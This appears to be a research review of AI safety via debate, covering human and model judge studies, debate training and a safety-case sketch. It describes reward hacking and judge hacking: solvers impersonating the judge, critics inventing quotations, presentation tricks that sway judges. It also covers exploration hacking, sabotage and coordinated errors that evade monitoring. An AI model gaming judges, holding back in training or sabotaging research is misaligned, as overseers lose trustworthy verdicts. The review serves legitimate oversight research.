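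For each topic, participants first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they haven't. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this case that the United States restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and gave up. The debaters argued over these statements in three turns of up to 100 words. One cited Concorde, and the other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Participants then chose again. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

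Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one (*p* = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score was not clearly above 50%. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and gave a verdict before moving on to a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the published one but better supported. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one,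 a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain. Even with all 324 debate judges, a ten-point gap in final accuracy is not statistically significant (*p* is about 0.11), because only 80 people judged consultancies.

In the main group, most of the gain came from people with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Accuracy among the others rose from 62% to 70%. Each subgroup had fewer than 50 people, and neither change is statistically significant on its own.

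Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit does carry over. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and 58.4% is not distinguishable from guessing.

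### Groups of human judges

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = 0.028).

Most of that 19-point rise comes from the debate, because both figures use the same voting rule. Voting itself raised accuracy from about 59% for individuals to 65.3%. A plain majority vote scored 62.5%, about what three independent judges would score if each were right 59% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence produced the correct answer in only two more of the 72 groups.

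Discussing a debate did not help people judge it more accurately. Groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, one person discussed the debate with two models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

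### Models that already knew the answer

The results for model judges were mixed. This table leaves out the versions in which the researchers gave the models beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
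| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The first five models were more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate. They had probably seen the facts about Concorde in training, so they had few errors to correct. GPT-5.2's gain comes from 13 corrections and two new errors in 198 verdicts. Those verdicts cover only about 100 debates, each shown in two orders, so a *p*-value of 0.044 is weak evidence of a real improvement. The experiment shows that debate does little for a judge who already knows the answer, but it is weaker evidence on whether models are worse than people at learning from a debate.

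The order of the arguments strongly affected the three small models. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. All three models' losses came mainly from debates where the argument for the true statement came second.

Carro and colleagues created judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models were also told to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model balanced these two instructions.

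Panels of three or seven models did no better. No procedure significantly raised accuracy between the start and the final verdict, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. In uniform panels of three, judges with the right answer gave in to a wrong majority 25.8% of the time, while judges with the wrong answer gave in to a right majority 17.7% of the time. This difference is not significant after correction.

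The pattern was reversed in panels of seven that mixed models, where 11.1% of correct minorities gave way, compared with 27.8% of mistaken ones. The difference between mixed and uniform panels of seven is significant and fits the theory that a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment can't show that mixing models caused the difference. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, only three points above their accuracy before the debate.

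### Tricks of presentation

The debaters in these experiments argued in their natural style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) instead gave one debater a style designed to exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

They used four detective stories. One debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had suspected that person. The judge reads the debate but not the story. Each side describes the scene, makes its accusation and then gives a rebuttal. The researchers generated one ordinary debate per story as a control, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

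- keep returning to the facts that side presented first (anchoring)
- use more words and add another supporting reason (verbosity)
- use technical or legal-sounding language (jargon)
- rely on a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options

With two versions for each side, there were 64 altered debates and four controls. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

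Of the 297 people who read an altered debate, 58.6% sided with the debater using the trick. The researchers altered each side about equally often, so if the tricks had no effect, this figure would have been about 50%. The difference is 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (*p* = 0.002).

The comparison with the control debates is less tidy:

| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
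|---|---|---|
| No tricks (control) | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker uses a trick | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker uses a trick | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker did 21 points worse than in the control when the second speaker used a trick, but gained nothing by using one. The control group is small, and its true figure could be between about 60% and 81%. The tricks evidently can change verdicts, but this experiment doesn't establish that they work equally well for both speakers. It also can't be used to rank the tricks, because the estimated shifts ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for verbosity, with about 75 judges for each trick, and none was significant on its own.

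Few people noticed the trick in the altered debates. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported some biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a control. Only 30% correctly named the side that used the trick, and 11% named both the side and the trick. The 88 people who correctly named the side had chosen it less often than the others had (48% against 63%, *p* = 0.014), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Noticing the trick may have protected them, but the question came after the verdict, and people who have already rejected a case may be more willing to call it biased.

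Two features of the design probably make the tricks look more powerful than they would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent answered the original accusation and could not point out the false choice or translate the jargon. They conclude that presentation sways judges even when the other side can respond, but in their experiment the other side could not respond to the tricks. However, these debaters only followed written instructions, and a model trained to win might discover more effective tricks.

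Some of the study's smaller findings depend heavily on which stories people read. For example, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Speaking first may be an advantage, or the two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier. The results can't separate these explanations because the speaking order was the same in every version of a story.

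Similarly, 56 people said they had relied on physical evidence, and 77% of them were right, but all except three of the 56 had read one of the same two stories. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, found the thief. Of the 16 who gave other reasons, only four did, and many suspected a colonel with large pockets. Telling judges to look for physical clues might help, but this comparison doesn't test that because these people chose their own reasons.

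### Debaters with beliefs of their own

A debater assigned the false answer may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters, using moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They counted a model's most frequent answer over five runs as its belief and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, leaving 145 of 300. Four models then argued both sides against one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

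All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. This advantage would favor true answers only where the models' beliefs are correct, because a model with a sincere misconception would have the same advantage.

The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the result. When it judged the same question again with different debaters, it chose the same position 78% to 86% of the time. Models with similar training often share opinions, so a debater arguing for its own belief may often have argued for the judge's too. When another model compared individual arguments without judging a debate, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant.

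Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, then chose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's supposed view. If debaters can choose their answers and know what the judge believes, they may therefore both defend the judge's mistake.

The second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings when debaters took turns. The small models in the 2026 study instead favoured whichever argument came first, so the direction of the bias depends on the judge and the format. If both sides write at the same time, a developer can show the judge each debate in both orders. If the second speech answers the first, swapping them would make the exchange incoherent, so the debaters have to hold a new debate with the other side starting.

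### Where the human results conflict

A debate can give people useful information while its style still sways them, so the gains that Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues measured are compatible with the shift that Liu and colleagues found. The effects are similar in size, since debate raised accuracy by about seven points in one study and ten in the other, and the tricks in Liu and colleagues' study moved verdicts by about nine. Most of the benefit could disappear if only the dishonest debater used the tricks and the effects simply added up, but the tricks might largely cancel out if both debaters used them. This comparison is only rough because the tasks are so different.

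Results differ on how well people judge an ordinary debate. In the detective controls, 37 of 72 judges found the culprit, no better than guessing, while judges were right 70% of the time after debates about COVID-19. The detective cases may have been unusually hard because the innocent suspect looked suspicious. Nobody measured how well those judges would have done without the arguments, such as after reading only the descriptions of the scene, so the arguments could have helped them, harmed them or had no effect.

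The studies also had different results on confidence. In the study of unfamiliar science, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. In the detective study, people who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. A developer who wants to keep only confident verdicts, or give them more weight in a vote, would first have to check that confident verdicts are more often correct on that kind of question.

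A fairer test of the tricks would record a verdict before the accusations and let the opponent read the altered speech before replying. It would also have a lone consultant use the same tricks, since consultants can use jargon and false choices too. Even without special instructions, consultants in the COVID-19 study who argued for a wrong answer talked people out of about half of their correct answers.

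## What happens when models are trained by debate?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of the experiments described so far used debaters that weren't trained to win. Training is the harder test because the model tries many arguments and the training algorithm makes the winning ones more likely. If the judge tends to believe false claims in bold type, the model will learn to make them, even if it would never have done so when only told to debate.

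Training also has a different aim, which is to make the model give better answers. The judge's verdict serves only as a reward, so a judge who is often wrong can still be useful if right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average. Carro and colleagues see the poor results of their weak model judges as a reason to worry about fully automated training. The worry is reasonable, but a judge's accuracy before training doesn't show whether such training will work, because training can make the judge's errors much worse or leave them harmless.

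After Michael's talk, someone asked whether rewarding debaters for winning teaches them to manipulate people. He replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation.

### Training debaters on hidden stories

In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained debaters on stories hidden from the judge, but this did not make the judge significantly more accurate. A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael did improve judge accuracy by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions against a copy of itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes their work.

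The researchers first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier studies, because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They then had the debater write two speeches at each turn, played out the debate after each one, and recorded how confident the judge became in the debater's answer. Training made the debater more likely to produce the more convincing speech of each pair, whether or not its answer was correct.

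The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Training also raised the consultant's share of verdicts from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The debater learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant learned to repeat itself, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debater's skills also carried over better to another judge, GPT-4o, which suggests that the consultant had learned what worked on the judge used in training.

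Refutation contributed little to the improvement. Averaged over all versions of the models, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches from two opposing consultants side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's speeches. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, did as well as two-turn debates.

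The debaters also had assigned sides, so they could not learn to choose the right answer. In his talk, Michael called this the missing step. The supervisor had become more accurate, but the goal is a more accurate model.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated it by sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model judged the results. The group imitated training the solver by choosing the highest-scoring of ten or twenty solutions, and training the critic by choosing the critique that lowered a solution's score most. The sampling and judging cost about $500 per question, and the main experiment had only 28 questions, a mix of programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean.

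When the researchers chose solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy on the programming problems fell as the scores rose. Adding a critic prevented this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

However, choosing the strongest critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques usually helped much more. If the same is true of training, developers may not need to train the critic, although the original proposal relies on both sides improving against each other. Arcadia Alignment leaves the question open because the experiment could not detect small effects and the solver may not have been under enough pressure to exploit an ordinary critic.

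One published example shows what this kind of selection rewards. A program must calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a shape made of equal arms that meet at a centre. For *N* arms of length *M*, the program used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1). The judge was 59% confident in the program after reading a critique in which the search for a counterexample failed. Confidence fell to 0% with another critique, which used the case of two arms of length 1. The formula gives 6 for this case, but the right answer, according to the critique, is 4.

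The right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one end. Each two-step trip back through the centre then has an even chance of reaching the other end, so getting there takes four more steps on average, or five in total. The program was wrong, so the judge was right to reject it, but the critique that persuaded the judge also contained a false calculation.

### One model as solver and critic

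In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a full training experiment in which the solver chose its own answer. The model being trained was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems were similar to AIME competition problems. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

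Each debate has four steps:

1. The model, acting as solver, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

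The solver and the critic can both reason privately before writing. About half of each batch trains each role, and both halves update the same model.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers improve.

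The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge votes on the solution without a critique. They also trained a model directly on the correct answers to estimate what a perfect judge would achieve. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

### Measuring judge hacking

A rising reward may mean that the solver is getting better at mathematics or better at fooling the judge. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

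(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

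Suppose the solver gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and neither the solver nor the critic has learned to fool the judge. If the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100, or about 0.52. The table compares this case with one where the solver has learned to fool the judge and one where the critic has.

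| | Undamaged judge | Fooled by the solver | Fooled by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 68 | 25 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The reward moves in opposite directions depending on who is hacking the judge, but the coefficient falls in both cases.

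Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then dropped while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

### How much debate gained

These are the highest accuracies each kind of training reached on the test problems:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 0.7263 |
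| Debate | 0.7474 |
| Correct answers | 0.7730 |

RLAIF scored 0.7263, debate scored 0.7474, and training on the correct answers scored 0.7730. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on the correct answers (0.0211 of 0.0467).

That percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. Given the published margins of error, it could be anywhere from about 17% to almost 80%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. There was also only one run on correct answers, compared with three for RLAIF and four for debate.

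Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. Comparing the peaks makes RLAIF look better than it would be in practice, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training and could easily go past the peak.

Kenton and colleagues checked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about by having solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training play one another. They saw no clear sign of cycles. At first, later versions tended to beat earlier ones, but after about 40% of training neither side was clearly improving.

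Debate training took longer to peak, partly because the researchers had to make each update a quarter of the usual size to keep the two roles stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

### What the solver learned to do

When trained without a critic, the solver learned to include comments in its solution written as if by the judge, or by the critic it had been told to expect. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge examined the solutions less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

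Such tricks spread easily because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model trained with a judge showed a much smaller gap in reward between new and practised problems. Learning to persuade a judge seems to generalise better than learning mathematics, so a model could learn a trick from a few problems where it works and then use it everywhere.

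With a critic, the solver did not develop the impersonation habit, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept checking solutions step by step. The critic learned two main tactics. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which won a few votes but rarely a majority.

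In most runs, the critic's instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because it received no reward when the judge accepted one. Instructing the critic instead to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

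Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique alone. In earlier trials with the normal judge, the rebuttal had not helped.

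This is the best evidence so far that a further round of argument can help in training, but the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied in bold type and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why the verdicts improved.

Nobody has yet trained a deeper recursive debate successfully, and the prover in Guan and Hou's attempt hardly changed during training.

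In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. During training it soon learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. With the normal judge, verdicts again stayed reliable for longer when there was a critic.

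A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, which is unsurprising because the reward encourages critics to attack correct solutions even without that instruction. The judge believed many of the critic's claims, but the solver still improved about as much as usual. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that following a misleading instruction is a mild kind of dishonesty, because the model loses nothing if it stops misleading the judge. A model that had learned to deceive for reasons of its own might be harder to correct.

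### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' post. They warn that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The critic also has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to anticipate every attack.

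Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy did not fall. But the limit also restricts honest critics. Explaining an error in a long argument may take more than 150 words, and the judge may then accept a wrong answer that a fuller critique would have exposed.

Several alternatives did no better than RLAIF:

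- Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking.
- Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became worse.
- Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not learn, gave results similar to RLAIF or worse in early trials.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the last of these that the critic must train alongside the solver. This seems to contradict the best-of-*N* study, where an ordinary critic was enough, possibly because a solver repeatedly trained against a fixed critic can learn its weaknesses, but has little opportunity to do so when the best of ten or twenty attempts is simply selected. Neither result is strong enough to establish whether the critic must be trained too.

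The judge also limits what a better critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently tell right from wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge stuck to its first impression.

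### Critics that objected to everything

A smaller experiment from 2026 had less reassuring results. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The debates were about problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In one version the critic spoke once, and in another the solver could reply before the critic spoke again. Each training step used 512 debates, eight for each of 64 problems.

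The solver's accuracy on new problems rose throughout. With the weak judge, it ended between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". Sometimes the critic said in its first speech that a solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its last. When the judge was another copy of the Qwen model, the same thing happened more slowly, and debate no longer had a clear advantage in accuracy.

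The solver could keep improving while the judge got worse because this kind of training compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, and the solver learns to produce more of them. The solver stops learning only when the critic wins every time, because all attempts then receive the same reward. That may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' trials without a word limit but kept rising here.

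The two groups disagree about why their results differ. The experimenters behind the smaller study blame the rules, under which the critic earns a reward only for rejections and speaks last. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues blame the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of them, so the experimenters had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left less for either role to learn.

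Neither explanation is sufficient. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic was also rewarded only for rejections and had the last word, yet the verdicts stayed reliable. But their critic bluffed in much the same way when the judge was weak, and dominated the debate when allowed to write at length, even though the problems were hard.

Differences in the strength of the judge and the length of the critiques fit both sets of results better. The smaller study used a weak judge and allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens (several hundred words). Rerunning it with a 100-word limit would test this explanation. The original results also come from only one run of each version, and the experimenters say they spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for the version without a critic.

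### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics, researchers can see judge hacking as it happens, because they can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. A developer who trains a model to write policy reports has no correct answers to compare with, but could still notice a critic that wins every time by looking at the rewards. A critic that wins slightly too often with bad objections would be much harder to detect.

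Objections are also easier to check in mathematics, where a critic can often point to a specific line. If a critic says a report gives too little weight to rural voters, the judge may have nothing definite to check, and persuasive language could matter more.

These experiments may, however, understate how useful debate is, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a real error and still reach the right number, so a judge that finds an error may still have to solve the problem itself. On tasks that assess the reasoning, the judge could reject a solution once a critic identifies one serious flaw.

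Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of the training, as a substitute for correct answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used this method, without debate, on tasks that have no answer key. When the small model Qwen3-4B was the judge in training, the scores it gave rose quickly, but scores from the stronger judge, the larger gpt-oss-120b, showed only limited improvement, so most of the apparent progress was not real.

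A judge that was not used in training can also be fooled. In the same study, a model trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which another model grades the answers. The trained model had learned to add requirements to the user's request. Its own answer met them, which could make the competing answer look incomplete. A critic could tell the judge that the user never asked for those things. Kenton and colleagues plan to extend debate training to such tasks.

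## What could a developer claim about a model trained by debate?

A developer who has trained a model by debate still has to decide whether it is safe to use. The developer can justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers split the main claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. They also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would make the evidence worthless.

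Buhl and colleagues, then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sketched a safety case of this kind for debate. They do not think a developer could make such a case convincingly with current techniques, and the sketch is useful largely because it identifies the missing evidence.

### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

Their example is a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. They don't ask questions that involve value judgements.

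The main danger in the sketch is sabotage. The model might fake data or hide a bug so that the company draws the wrong conclusion. To rule this out, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only in a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the model.
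4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

### Has the model done its best?

For the first claim, the developer needs a proof that such debaters can exist without an unrealistic amount of computation, and evidence that training has found them. Rewards that stop rising are some evidence, but they may also level off because the model is stuck or holding back, even though a better strategy exists.

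Holding back is possible because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. A model trying to hide a good counterargument from people could avoid ever using it in training. Its rewards would then level off, just as they would if it had no better argument. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider it the main threat to the first claim, though they admit this is mostly a hunch.

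The developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If he can't reduce her reward much, she probably wasn't holding back. But this works only if Bob is doing his best, and he may be a copy of Alice. Another is to check that the model does at least as well as the best of many attempts by a weaker, trusted model. Buhl and colleagues expect a solution to also require new ways of examining a model's internal workings.

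In a comment on the version that UK AISI posted online, a reader raised the most serious objection to this part of the plan. Suppose the model knows a password that people could easily check. If the password is 12 random letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, so training will never reward the right one unless the model chooses to reveal it. To cover this case, a guarantee would have to ensure that the model tells us everything it knows that we can verify. The reader thinks this is nearly as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI.

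Buhl and colleagues hope it is easier, because whether a model is missing out on reward is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming. But a well-defined problem can still be hard, as the password example shows. The reader also thought developers could handle some kinds of exploration hacking at some levels of ability, which might be enough for a model only slightly better than people.

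### Does winning require the truth?

The second claim needs a proof that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long debate that follows every argument and counterargument. Obfuscated arguments would invalidate that proof. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem when arguments are stable, but Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that arguments in AI research are usually stable.

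The developer must also show that the impossibly long debate would itself reach the truth. It might not if, for example, a word changes meaning between sub-claims. Alice could use "reliable" to mean "gives the same result every time" in one sub-claim and "gives the right result" in another. A judge who sees only one sub-claim at the bottom of the tree wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can catch this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate can't.

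The judge's errors are a bigger concern. Random errors should average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones, which is called judge hacking. Because the sketch uses a model to simulate the human judges, systematic errors can come from the humans' own mistakes or from the model's failure to predict how the humans would judge. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how often human judges err, but the result may not carry over to questions without known answers. No one knows how low the error would have to be, either.

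A comment on UK AISI's research agenda suggests a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of the questions they might be asked in a debate. If those errors could reverse the conclusion, the protocol should report uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion depends on a majority of 100 human judgements, and up to three could be wrong. The protocol could then accept a 60 to 40 result but not a 52 to 48 one.

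Another reader worried that debates would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered. People answer such questions through slow philosophical reasoning, which the reader thought a clever debater could easily mislead. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar. A later reply from Irving's side gave the example of an overseer who knows Newtonian physics but not relativity, and can still recognise a question that lies beyond the older theory. Under this approach people can't use everything the AI knows, so it fails if they need the missing answers to keep up with a competitor.

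### Why the training never stops

A model may meet new kinds of question once it is in use, or it may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues address both problems by continuing to train the model after deployment. Debaters argue over every answer and every action in the datacentre, for example whether an action is the right next step, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the verdicts. Because training never ends, a model that waits for it to end before misbehaving would keep behaving well.

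This corrects bad behaviour only after it has happened, so the developer also needs a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, *T* the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that remains after training. Under the sketch's assumptions, the total loss is at most proportional to:

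ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

The first term covers losses while the model adapts to new situations. If *T* grows a hundredfold, this term grows only tenfold, so its loss per decision shrinks. The second term covers errors that debate doesn't catch, and it grows a hundredfold. Both terms are multiplied by ρ. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous, and the limit the formula sets on losses is too high to be useful, however quickly the developer retrains.

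### How many errors are too many?

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose 0.1% of a model's actions are bad, and that each is an independent accident:

| Setting | Actions per run | Bad actions needed for serious harm | Chance of serious harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentre with frequent resets | 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 9 million |
| Datacentre with resets a tenth as often | 10,000 | 10 | 54% |
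| A system that can do serious harm in one action | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

The error rate is the same in every row. It is acceptable in the first setting and unacceptable in the other two.

A model that wanted to sabotage the research would not make its errors independently. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1% allows 100 bad actions. If the model made ten bad actions in each of ten runs and none in the others, it could sabotage those ten runs without exceeding the average. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* acknowledges that online training works only on average and that individual outputs could still be dishonest. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run.

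Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error that goes undetected. In their proposal, a separately trained version of the model also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeated debates help less if they all tend to miss the same errors. Resets are meant to stop the model from building on earlier sabotage, but copies of the same model might follow the same plan without communicating.

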